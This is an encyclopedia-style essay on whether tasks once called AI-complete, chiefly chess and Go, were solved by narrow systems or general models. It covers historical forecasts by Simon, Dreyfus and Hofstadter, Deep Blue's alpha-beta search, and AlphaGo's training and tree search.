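# Whether tasks once thought to need general intelligence were beaten by narrow systems or by general models

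## What "AI-complete", "narrow" and "general" mean

An AI-complete task is one that people believe only a machine with general, human-level intelligence could do, so that solving it would amount to solving artificial intelligence as a whole. Researchers began using the label in the 1980s for tasks such as vision and understanding language. Machines now do much of what the label covered, and they also win at chess and Go, which many people had taken as tests of intelligence. Some of these machines are narrow systems that do only one task, while others are general models that learned the task along with many unrelated ones. Which kind did each task matters to a practical dispute over whether narrow systems can give people what they want from AI or whether they need general ones.

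### Where the label came from

An "AI-complete" problem is as hard as the central problem of AI, making computers as intelligent as people. This definition comes from a footnote in Mallery (1988), *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, which credits the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo with coining the term. Mallery was surveying computer models of political decisions, including programs that analyse political texts by counting words. These programs can detect what a speaker cares about but not which side the speaker is on, because they don't represent what the sentences mean. A program that understood the text would do better, but Mallery called that problem AI-complete and thought its full solution might be a long way off. Erik Mueller had already used the term in a 1987 dissertation, which called daydreaming another AI-complete problem and added that whoever solved any one problem in AI could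 solve all the others.

Montalvo's analogy was with NP-completeness, which has a precise definition. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Suppose a delivery firm asks whether a van can visit fifty towns in under a thousand kilometres. Finding such a route may be very hard, but checking a proposed one takes only addition. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP can be rewritten as a case of it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP. In 1972 Richard Karp proved 21 problems NP-complete by showing how to do the rewriting.

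The AI version borrows the conclusion that solving one problem solves them all, but does so without rewriting one problem as another. The *AI-complete* entry in the Jargon File, a long-running glossary of programmers' slang, shows this. It defines an AI-complete problem as one that is "just too hard", and its two examples are building a system that sees as well as a human and building one that understands and speaks a language as well as a human. According to the entry, both look like separate modules, but every attempt so far had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" they seemed to require. The 1991 and 2003 texts differ only in the year given after "so far".

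Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012) collects the reasons that Stuart Shapiro's 1992 encyclopedia of AI gave for calling particular fields AI-complete. Understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would also be a complete intelligent system. Vision qualifies too, if "interpreting" an image is taken broadly enough. These arguments depend on the words "complete" and "broadly enough". A program that sorts photographs of cats from those of dogs interprets images in some sense, but nobody thinks it needs general intelligence. Whether a machine has done an AI-complete task therefore depends on how much of the task the test covered.

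Translation went on the list for the same reason as language in general. LessWrong's *AI-complete*, an entry on a discussion site about AI and rationality, attributes this to the broad general knowledge that arbitrary sentences seem to require. To translate "She put the bat back in its cage" into German, a translator has to choose between *Fledermaus*, the animal, and *Schläger*, the bat used to hit balls. The grammar doesn't help, so the translator has to know that people keep animals in cages. One could write a rule for bats and cages, but the next sentence will need a different rule, and there is no obvious end to them. Driving is on many lists because of a similar worry that a car in traffic will sooner or later meet something its designers never thought of.

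### Why it is a belief and not a theorem

Proving a problem AI-complete in the way that Karp proved problems NP-complete requires exact definitions of the problem and the class it belongs to, and a procedure for turning every other problem in the class into it. For most AI tasks, all three are missing. For example, researchers have not agreed on what would count as a full solution to vision, and nobody has shown how to turn a perfect vision system into a translator. In ordinary use, according to LessWrong, the term mostly means that a problem is hard in a certain qualitative way.

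Several people have tried to define "AI-complete" better. Yampolskiy imagines a "human oracle", a function that can do whatever any human mind can do, and calls a problem an AI problem if this oracle can solve it. An AI problem is AI-complete if a polynomial-time procedure can convert any other AI problem into a case of it. Under this definition, the Turing Test, in which a machine must converse so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person, is AI-complete because the judge can pose any AI problem as a question.

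This result is close to true by construction, because it concerns an unlimited test in which the judge may ask anything that any human could answer. It doesn't show how much general ability a high score on a few hundred fixed questions reflects, which is the kind of evidence people actually have.

Yampolskiy says that chess is not AI-complete, because a starting position on a standard board can hold only a limited amount of information and so cannot encode an arbitrary question. That seems right, but he wrote it fifteen years after IBM's Deep Blue, a specialist machine, had beaten the world champion. Under the formal definition, chess was never AI-complete, so Deep Blue's win is no evidence about tasks that are. Learning from chess requires the looser sense of the term, which depends on what people believed beforehand. The looser sense is also the useful one for judging today's forecasts,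 since they too are beliefs without proofs.

An older formalisation makes the role of belief explicit. In 2003 Luis von Ahn and colleagues, who worked on the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, defined a hard AI problem as one that no current program can solve and that the AI community agrees is hard. Yampolskiy rightly remarks that this amounts to a democratic vote among researchers. A problem also stops qualifying as soon as somebody writes a program that solves it, which may be an advantage given this label's track record.

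### General method, general model, general system

AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, part of a 2021 report by a Stanford study panel, draws a common distinction between narrow and general AI. Narrow AI aims at systems that excel at specific tasks, and general AI at systems with the flexibility and adaptability of human intelligence. The panel classed every leading application of its day as narrow. This is a demanding standard for "general", and it leaves a wide range of possible systems between the two categories. Contributors to LessWrong treat generality as a matter of degree. They consider a language model fairly general, because text is such a large domain, but less general than a person.

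Much of the remaining confusion arises because people call methods, trained models and deployed systems "general", and one of these can be general when another is not.

A general method is a learning or search procedure that engineers can apply to many tasks. A trained model is the result of such a procedure. It consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for each input. A model is general if it does many unrelated tasks with the same weights. A deployed system is what a user interacts with. It contains one or more models, plus instructions, filters, databases and any other software the builders add.

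The AI100 panel observed that the method behind DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was general, while the player itself was not. Engineers could use the same kind of training for another game, but the weights trained on Go worked only for Go.

A narrow system can contain a general model. For example, a railway company might build a program to handle refund claims from a language model that can also write essays, translate and explain tax law. The company instructs the model to discuss only refunds and adds a filter that blocks all other requests. If the filter fails, the program might help a passenger with a tax return. A small model trained only on old refund claims would produce nonsense in the same situation, because it lacks the ability to do anything else. Passengers would see both programs as "narrow AI", but the two are very different for someone who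 prefers narrow systems on safety grounds.

Some systems combine a general model with a specialist part, such as a chess engine or a program that checks proofs. For these hybrid systems, it is more useful to find out which part solved the task than to ask whether the whole system was narrow or general.

### How the systems learn, and how to rate them

Pretraining means training a model on very broad data before giving it a particular task. Language models are pretrained on text, by predicting missing pieces of it. In the AI100 panel's example, a model given the opening "I really enjoyed reading your" should assign a much higher probability to "book" or "article" than to "coffee". The text itself contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it by hand, and developers can use as much text as they can collect.

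Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on examples of a particular task. Because it starts from the pretrained weights, it usually needs far fewer examples than training from scratch. Fine-tuning makes it harder to classify systems as narrow or general. Suppose a team pretrains a model on a large part of the web and then fine-tunes it to answer one kind of quiz question. The result may work only as a quiz program, but its success may depend on the broad knowledge it gained in pretraining. Whether it counts as a win for narrow systems depends on whether one cares more about what the program can do or where its ability came from.

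In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. It acts, often inside a simulator, receives a reward based on how well it did, and adjusts itself to earn more. AlphaGo's only reward signal was winning or losing the game. Outside games, a programmer usually has to define the reward, and the definition tends to be specific to the task. But the method can be used for both narrow and general systems. Developers use it to train programs that play a single game, and also to train broad language models further after pretraining.

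Claims about strength at games usually come as Elo ratings, after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised the scale for chess. A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With equal ratings, d is zero and the formula gives 0.5. A gap of 200 points gives about 0.76, 400 gives about 0.91, and 800 gives about 0.99. After each game, ratings move in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores, so a favourite who only draws loses points. Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful, and only among players who have met or have opponents in common. A rating of 2,800 among computers that play only one another may not indicate the same strength as 2,800 among people.

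### Two readings of the record

On one reading, the history is a series of failed predictions about what machines would need. People said that certain tasks, such as chess, required general intelligence, and then narrow systems did them with no understanding of anything else. There is therefore no strong reason to trust the same prediction about remaining tasks, such as curing diseases or designing better batteries. On this view, most of what people hope to get from AI does not require general AI.

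On the other reading, narrow systems solved the tasks that had fixed rules or a limited subject. Tasks that depend on open-ended knowledge, such as what people keep in cages, remained unsolved until developers had broad models trained on a large part of what people have written. On this view, the people who called language AI-complete were roughly right, because the task did need something general, even if it was less than a human mind.

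Mallery made an early argument similar to the second reading. AI systems in 1988 gained depth by narrowing their coverage, and Mallery thought it was harder to broaden a deep, narrow system than to deepen a broad, shallow one. Narrow systems relied on improvised methods, so each new domain required new knowledge and new tricks. He also noticed that fairly simple programs could capture a good deal of expert knowledge, while common sense remained "practically inscrutable". Both observations have partly held up. But Mallery admitted that there were few broad research efforts, and the narrow systems he had in mind used handwritten rules. AlphaGo weakens his argument, since a general learning method can produce a deep specialist without new handwritten rules for each domain.

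The second reading needs more evidence than the first. One narrow system that really does a task refutes the claim that the task needs general intelligence. A general model that does a task first proves much less, because someone might have built a narrow system for it later but saw no point once the general model worked. The second reading therefore needs a pattern across many cases and some explanation of why the pattern holds. The first reading is harder to extend to tasks that remain unsolved, because the tasks that narrow systems have already done may well be the ones that suited them best.

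The choice matters to people who propose narrow superhuman systems as an alternative to general AI. They want to build, say, a program that designs drugs far better than any chemist but can do nothing else, so that we get the benefit without creating a machine that could plan, persuade or write its own software. If the first reading is right, this policy would sacrifice little, since narrow systems would still come to do most of the valuable tasks, perhaps somewhat later. If the second is right, the policy means either giving up the tasks that rely on open-ended knowledge or doing them with general models behind filters, like the railway's refund desk, which would largely defeat the proposal's purpose. On either reading, the proposal restricts models rather than methods, so its supporters can use training methods as general as they like if the trained model is narrow.

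## Chess: the forecasts and Deep Blue

For decades chess was the standard example of a task that would take real intelligence. In May 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM machine that could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Forecasters had made two different claims, often without separating them, and could easily be right about one and wrong about the other. The first was that computers would, or would never, outplay the best humans. The second was that a computer would need general intelligence to do so.

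### What people expected

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the first chess programs, suggested in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In a 1957 talk that he wrote with Newell, Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing.

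Simon and Newell forecast a computer chess champion as part of a larger programme, as the long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show. They observed that managers mostly face "ill-structured" problems, where the goal is vague or nobody knows a workable procedure. They thought that people solve these with heuristics, rules of thumb that usually help but can fail, and that programmers could give computers the same ones. They also forecast an important new theorem and music of real aesthetic value within the decade, and said machines would eventually handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

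Simon's chess forecast was off by thirty years, but he still called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again, in an email exchange with Rapaport titled *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998).

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reported in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that the Newell, Shaw and Simon program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves, and that no program could yet play even amateur chess. He attributed the failures in chess, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition all to a lack of certain kinds of information processing that people have and digital computers don't. One was "fringe consciousness", a background awareness that lets a player notice the promising part of the board without counting through the moves. On his account, if skilled chess depends on this awareness, no digital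 computer will ever play it.

Whether Dreyfus ever flatly said "never" is disputed. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* attributes to his 1992 book the view that formidable chess computers would remain science fiction. That would have been an odd claim in 1992, since the preface to *ComputerChess History*, from about 1990, already called Kasparov's defeat inevitable. On The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer, the day after the match, Dreyfus said everybody had known that computers would eventually win. His 1965 remark about amateur chess accurately described the programs of the day, but his argument implied much more, and it held up poorly. The New York Review of Books noted in a review of his later book that a program called MacHack had since beaten Dreyfus himself.

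Douglas Hofstadter gave the clearest version of the claim that chess needs general intelligence in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He guessed that some programs might be able to beat anyone at chess, but that "they will not be exclusively chess players". They would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as people. One might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry.

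Hofstadter's reason was that real intelligence depends on an ability to "jump out of the system", or stop working within a task and look at it from outside. A chess player does this by noticing that an opponent always avoids exchanges and choosing a plan that exploits the habit. Hofstadter thought that a program with this ability could not be confined to chess, because it could step outside chess as well. He also had some evidence from Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion, who had told him of experiments in which expert players relied on quickly recognising patterns, while programs relied on looking ahead through huge numbers of moves. Hearst concluded that programs without a general ability to recognise patterns and abstract concepts would never reach the top. The best programs of the mid-1970s played like good amateurs, which was consistent with his conclusion.

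Hofstadter and the optimists of 1958 disagreed about the future, but both thought that a machine that mastered chess would have something close to the core of human intelligence. Newell, Shaw and Simon expected a machine to master chess, so they expected it to have that intelligence. Hofstadter thought such intelligence was far off, so he doubted that a program that only played chess could win. A champion that could only play chess would prove their shared assumption wrong, whether or not their predicted dates were right.

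### How Deep Blue chose a move

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) set out the basic scheme for a chess program, called minimax. The program looks ahead and scores the positions where its search ends, high if they favour White and low if they favour Black. It then works backwards, assuming that White always picks the move leading to the highest score and Black the move leading to the lowest.

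Chess is hard to search because a typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so each extra ply (one move by one player) multiplies the number of lines of play by about 35. Shannon distinguished "Type A" programs, which examine every line to a fixed depth, from "Type B" programs, which drop unpromising lines early. Type B programs save time but may discard the winning move.

Alpha-beta search saves time without that risk. Suppose White has three possible moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. The program searches two plies ahead, working through the replies from left to right, and scores each resulting position in pawns from White's point of view.

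| White's move | Scores after Black's replies | Value of the move to White |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3, +1, +2 | exactly +1 |
| B | −2, skipped, skipped | −2 at most |
| C | +4, 0, skipped | 0 at most |

After move A, Black's best reply leaves White one pawn ahead, so White can be sure of at least +1. After B, the first reply already gives −2. The other two replies can't help White, because Black would not choose one that was better for White. B is therefore worse than A whatever the remaining scores are, and the program skips them. After C, the first reply gives +4, so the program has to check the next one. That gives 0, which is below +1, so the program can stop there. It chooses A after scoring six positions instead of nine, and a full search would have chosen A too.

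Alpha-beta pruning is named after two numbers that the program tracks as it searches deeper. Alpha is the best score that White can already guarantee, and beta is the best that Black can. The program abandons any line that either player would avoid given those guarantees.

Alpha-beta pruning saves a great deal of work in a deep tree. With b moves in each position and an even depth of d plies, minimax scores b^d final positions. If the program examines the best moves first, alpha-beta scores about 2 × b^(d/2). For 35 moves and 12 plies, this cuts the number from about 3.4 billion billion to about 3.7 billion. A machine that scores 100 million positions a second would need over a thousand years for the full search and about 37 seconds with alpha-beta. No program orders its moves perfectly, so the real saving is smaller. The Computer History Museum's *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning*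 describes combining the two techniques as the best approach to chess programming.

Deep Blue's designers built this search into hardware. The machine described in *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) had 480 custom chess chips, each able to search more than two million positions a second. The whole system examined about 100 million positions a second when there were many forcing moves and closer to 200 million in quiet positions. It could therefore examine roughly 18 to 36 billion positions in the three minutes allowed for an average move.

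Deep Blue often played the start of a game without searching. It had an opening book of about 4,000 positions, chosen by hand by grandmasters, and played the stored move while the game stayed in the book. After that, it used statistics from 700,000 games between strong players to favour moves that had worked well before.

Once it had to search, software on the main computer explored the first few plies and passed the resulting positions to the chips, which searched further. Deep Blue also used selective extensions, which followed some lines well past the normal depth, to avoid misjudging positions where the search would otherwise have stopped too early. For example, if a line ends just after White's queen has captured a pawn, White seems to be a pawn up, but Black may take the queen on the next move. If one reply was clearly better than all the others, the program treated it as nearly forced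 and looked further along that line. Deep Blue was therefore a Type A program with some of the selectivity of Type B, but it used that selectivity mostly to search some lines more deeply rather than to drop others.

At the end of each line, a chip scored the position with an evaluation function. The function recognised about 8,000 features, such as an exposed king or a rook on an open file, and gave each a value that could depend on the rest of the position. The designers chose most of the features and set most of the values by hand. Deep Blue also had tables with the correct result for every position with five or fewer pieces, so it could look up those results instead of estimating them.

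None of this gave the machine an understanding of chess that it could use for anything else. Writing after an earlier match in 1996, Davis pointed out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue could only produce "a next move of extraordinary quality". It couldn't say what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever stand on a white one.

### The match

Kasparov won that 1996 match 4–2. Davis took the result as partial support for Hofstadter. He thought the forecast about chess programs was plainly wrong, because such a narrow machine could already beat almost anyone. But Kasparov had won by stepping outside the game, finding Deep Blue's weaknesses and steering play towards them. Hofstadter had said an intelligent player could do this and a chess program could not. Davis acknowledged that this advantage might not survive the next version of Deep Blue.

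Most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six in his 1997 rematch with Deep Blue, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, and his rating had just reached a record 2,820. Deep Blue won the match, played in New York from 3 to 11 May, by 3½ points to 2½. It won two games, lost one and drew three, according to the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997).

Kasparov resigned game two in a position he could possibly have drawn, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. His adviser Frederic Friedel explained on television that Kasparov had assumed a computer playing so well must have calculated everything. Friedel thought game two lost Kasparov the match. In game six, Kasparov blundered early and resigned after about an hour.

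Six games with a one-point margin are weak evidence about who was the stronger player. That score, if typical, would correspond to a gap of about 60 Elo points, and a couple of different results would have reversed it. People went on arguing about human chances for years. *AI-completeness* (Chow, 2007) discussed a suggestion by the logician Harvey Friedman that a team of grandmasters with days to think about each move could still easily beat any computer. By 2020, Conversable Economist simply stated that computers were stronger than people. But the 1997 result already counted against Hofstadter's claim that a program good enough to beat anyone would not be exclusively a chess player, because Deep Blue played only chess and had beaten the best player in the world.

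### Was it only brute force?

Many commentators said that Deep Blue had won without thinking. Dreyfus called it "brute force meaningless calculation". IBM encouraged this view by talking mainly about the speed of its hardware.

Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata argued in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (1997), written with Seirawan, that most of Deep Blue's improvement since 1996 had come from chess knowledge rather than speed. Deep Blue had become about twice as fast, but even with alpha-beta and its other techniques, each extra ply multiplied the work by four or five, so doubling the speed added only about half a ply. That could hardly explain why grandmasters saw a change in the character of its play, especially in its ability to treat different kinds of position differently.

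Simon and Munakata's arithmetic is right, and Deep Blue's design mostly supports their argument. Between the matches the team redesigned the chip's evaluation function and raised the number of features from about 6,400 to about 8,000. Simon and Munakata were wrong about the opening book, which they thought contained tens of thousands of game trees. The hand-made part held only about 4,000 positions. Their argument also explains only the difference between two very fast machines. It doesn't show that a slow machine with the same knowledge would have come close to Kasparov. Deep Blue needed both fast search and chess knowledge, and earlier history suggests that knowledge alone would not have been enough. At the 1980 computer championship a program called Belle won a playoff convincingly, and *Computer Chess and Search*, a 1991 survey, described this as perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper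 search more than makes up for missing knowledge.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher who had told his students in 1996 that computers were many years from challenging the best humans, objected to the word "blind". In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he asked readers to suppose that a grandmaster's skill comes from unconsciously comparing the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier. To the grandmaster, the right position would seem to come to mind by insight. If a computer did the same thing, we could watch it work through all 10,000 and would call it mechanical. McDermott argued that any successful explanation of intelligence will break it down into unintelligent steps, so the fact that Deep Blue's steps look stupid tells us little about whether it is intelligent.

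McDermott doubted that grandmasters search the way Deep Blue does, but his argument works even if the two play in completely different ways. Daniel Dennett made a similar point against Dreyfus on television, arguing that if we didn't know how Deep Blue worked, its intuition would impress us.

### Was chess too easy?

A better objection is that Deep Blue was narrow, and McDermott agreed with this one. He thought that breadth is the essence of intelligence, and that a machine has very little intelligence if it can't pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it has just won. He concluded that Deep Blue is "a little bit" intelligent.

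In *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, the philosopher Van Gelder (1997) reached a similar view by distinguishing formal intelligence from common sense. Formal intelligence works in domains like chess, where the rules define every move and nothing outside the board matters. Common sense works where nobody can list the options or say in advance what is relevant, as when someone asks how you are. Van Gelder credited Deep Blue with a good deal of formal intelligence and no common sense. The distinction is useful, but he drew a risky forecast from it. He thought machines might take centuries to acquire common sense, and would hold conversations only after scientists understood much better what ordinary people know and how they organise it. Language models could hold conversations within decades, before scientists had gained that understanding.

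The logician Selmer Bringsjord argued in 1998 that chess is too easy to be a test. As The Wilson Quarterly summarised his article, chess can in theory be reduced to mathematical operations, whereas a good story requires an author who understands the characters' inner lives. Bringsjord had spent seven years on a story-writing program, which could handle betrayal but not revenge or unrequited love, and he concluded that computers would never beat human storytellers. But the fact that chess is reducible in theory explains very little, because nobody can search every possible line of play, and a program that writes stories also consists of mathematical operations. His argument then rests on the claim that good fiction requires a particular human ability, and Hofstadter had made the same kind of claim about chess.

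John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, complained in *Science* in 1997 that computer chess had become a sport. He compared it to geneticists breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies. This is a fair criticism of chess as a research programme, though Simon and Munakata thought the machine did hold lessons about combining knowledge with search. It also helps to explain the result, because developers were competing to win, and the quickest way to win bypassed most of what researchers had hoped to learn from chess.

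### A correction or a moved goalpost?

People often stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. This is called the AI effect, and Hofstadter's 1979 book contains the joke that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Shannon anticipated this in 1950, when he wrote that a good chess program would force people either to admit that machines can think or to narrow their idea of thinking.

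A third response was to change one's mind about chess, as Hofstadter did in 1996 after Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He corrected a false belief about what the game demands and kept roughly the same idea of intelligence. The critics' demand for breadth also predates Deep Blue, so they did not invent it to discount the machine's success. Van Gelder traces the demand to Descartes, who proposed telling people from machines by their conversation and by the range of things they can do.

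Dreyfus has a weaker defence. In 1997 he said that computers could win at chess because it is "a completely isolated domain", unconnected to the rest of human life. Yet in 1965 he had used the failures of chess and translation programs as evidence of what all digital computers lack. Even then, he did think that some intelligent activities could be programmed and others couldn't. But if chess had always been one of the programmable activities, the failures of chess programs should never have counted as evidence about the others. Dennett's charge that he had moved the goalposts looks fair.

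Although Hofstadter corrected his view of chess, his error should still lower confidence in similar judgments about other tasks. He had judged what chess requires by looking at how people play it, and people judge what other tasks require in much the same way. He then said that music and literature were different because they need a soul. But he had already played two mazurkas to a lecture audience at the Eastman School of Music, one by Chopin and one by a composing program called EMI, and many of the faculty took the program's piece for the real Chopin. In 2014 he told a group of Google engineers that he had been "dead wrong" about chess, and that the progress of AI terrified him.

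### The claim that failed

Deep Blue showed that a machine could play chess at the level of the world champion without being generally intelligent. This holds even though its knowledge came from generally intelligent designers, and Van Gelder called its intelligence largely human intelligence in digital form. A pocket calculator also depends on its designers' knowledge, and nobody concludes that long division requires a generally intelligent machine. The dependence on designers does raise a practical worry that each new specialist system might need years of expert labour, though DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess without a hand-tuned evaluation function.

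The mistake was natural. People who play chess well use memory, concentration and planning that are useful elsewhere, so their skill is some evidence of wider ability. The same inference doesn't hold for a machine whose builders designed every part of it for chess.

It is harder to say how far the lesson extends, because chess suited Deep Blue's methods unusually well. McCarthy, quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, observed that chess programs depend on the limited effective branching of the game's tree. Chow proposed calling a problem AI-complete if the methods that solve it would carry over to every other problem that requires intelligence. Chess fails that test, because alpha-beta search and a table of piece values give no clue how to produce original mathematics. Chow suggested that anyone who still wanted to defend a game as AI-complete switch to Go, where the best programs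 of 2007 were "still hopelessly bad", though he expected that Go would not prove AI-complete either.

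## Go: self-play and the limits of superhuman specialists

After Deep Blue, Go replaced chess as the standard example of a game that machines could not play well. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and capture stones by surrounding them. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a player of the highest professional rank, by four games to one. AlphaGo was as narrow as Deep Blue, but it had learned most of its skill from examples and practice, and its successors needed less and less Go-specific knowledge.

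### Why Deep Blue's approach failed at Go

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, according to *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo. A 12-ply alpha-beta search that would take 37 seconds in chess at best would take about eight weeks in Go at the same speed.

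Evaluating positions was a worse problem. A chess program can get a rough score by counting pieces, but all stones in Go are alike. A stone's worth depends on whether its group will survive, and that can depend on stones on the far side of the board. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, no scientist managed to write down rules of thumb that worked. Searching deeper helps little if the program has no usable score for the positions it reaches.

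In 1997 the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told a reporter that it might take a hundred years, or longer, for a computer to beat people at Go. He added that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program within a few months. In a later article carried by the Deccan Herald, the reporter called this the prevailing wisdom. Hut was right about the programs of the day. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* analyses a 1998 game that one of the best, David Fotland's The Many Faces of Go, played with a handicap of 29 stones. But Hut overestimated the wait by about eighty years, whereas Simon had underestimated it for chess.

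Fotland thought a strong Go program would teach programmers more about making computers think like people than a strong chess program would, according to The Kurzweil Library's *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future* (2002).

Programmers first made progress by avoiding evaluation and using Monte Carlo rollouts instead. A rollout plays a game from the current position to the end with quick, partly random moves, and the average result of many rollouts serves as a score. Ten years after Deep Blue's win, while Chow was calling Go programs hopeless, Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown* reported on a new algorithm that could take on strong human players. By 2015 the best programs had reached strong amateur level, but experts still thought a win against a professional was at least a decade away.

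### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo used neural networks, which are models built from many layers of simple calculations, to select moves and evaluate positions in ways nobody could with handwritten rules. Its policy network gave each legal move a probability, so the search could concentrate on a few promising moves. Its value network estimated who would win from a position, so the search could stop before the end of the game.

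DeepMind trained the policy network to predict human players' moves, using about 30 million positions from their games. After three weeks of training on 50 graphics processors, it was right 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. A copy of this network then trained for a day through self-play, learning from games against earlier versions of itself, with winning as the only reward. It ended up beating the original in more than 80% of games.

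The improved network then played another 30 million games against itself, and DeepMind took one position from each to train the value network. An earlier version, trained on every position from the human games, had memorised results instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions in a game are almost identical and share the same result.

AlphaGo combined the networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations by repeating one step many times. The step begins at the current position and moves down the tree, taking at each point the move with the highest Q + u, where

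u = c × P × √(total visits to all moves here) / (1 + N)

Q is the average result so far of lines that begin with the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores. In the example below, c is 1 and the search has made 16 visits.

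| Move | P | N | Q | u | Q + u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 12 | +0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | +0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The search selects C because it hasn't tried that move yet, even though the policy network ranked it last. It adds the resulting position to the tree, and the policy network assigns probabilities to the moves available there. AlphaGo then evaluates the position with the value network and one fast rollout. Suppose the value network gives −0.2 and the rollout ends in a loss, which counts as −1. AlphaGo averages the two and gets −0.6.

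Finally, AlphaGo passes this result back up the tree. C now has one visit and an average of −0.6, so its total drops to about −0.19, and the search will take A next. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most often. The version that weighted the value network and rollouts equally won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of them.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games, although Fan Hui won two of five faster informal ones. AlphaGo lost only the fourth game of its match against Lee Sedol. *Computer Go* records that in May 2017 it also beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world.

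AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Go, unlike chess, seemed to require the pattern recognition that Eliot Hearst had thought essential, but AlphaGo recognised patterns only on a Go board. Fotland and others had not separated the claim that Go needs something like intuition from the claim that a machine with such intuition would think like a person in other ways too.

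### Taking the Go out of AlphaGo

The 2016 program relied on human games and on some Go knowledge its designers had written in, such as a check for whether a ladder, a common capturing sequence, would work. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, started from random moves with only the rules built in. It used a single network for both move probabilities and values.

Search makes this possible. Even with a poor network, looking ahead usually produces better moves than the network's first guess. DeepMind therefore had the program play itself, using search for every move, and then trained the network to reduce

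(z − v)² − π · log p

together with a small penalty on large weights. The first term is the squared gap between the predicted result v and the actual result z. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities p match π, the proportions in which the search visited each move. The network thus learns to guess at once what the search took time to find. A better network then makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

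AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and overtook its predecessor after 36 hours, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee, as Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reported. After 40 days its Elo rating was 5,185, against 3,739 for the version that played Lee, according to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). Taken literally, that gap means the older program would win about one game in 4,000. Human games had therefore been convenient but not necessary for building a stronger program.

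AlphaGo Zero still used the symmetry of Go, where rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move in only one direction. AlphaZero did not use it, and applied nearly identical settings to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces can return to the board. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), AlphaZero played 100 games against a leading program in each of the three.

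| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

The training times are short because DeepMind generated the games on 5,000 specialised chips. On one such chip, generating the chess games alone would have taken about five years. AlphaZero ran on a different kind of hardware from Stockfish and Elmo in their matches, so the exact margins are hard to interpret. But AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and did not lose a game, so its learned evaluation must have been far better than Stockfish's handwritten one.

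*Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first demonstration that a program can be both general and strong. As with AlphaGo, only the method was general, because DeepMind trained "a separate instance" for each game, with its own weights. The Go network couldn't process a chess position. It takes a 19-by-19 board as input and chooses among 362 moves, while the chess network takes an 8-by-8 board with several kinds of piece and chooses among 4,672.

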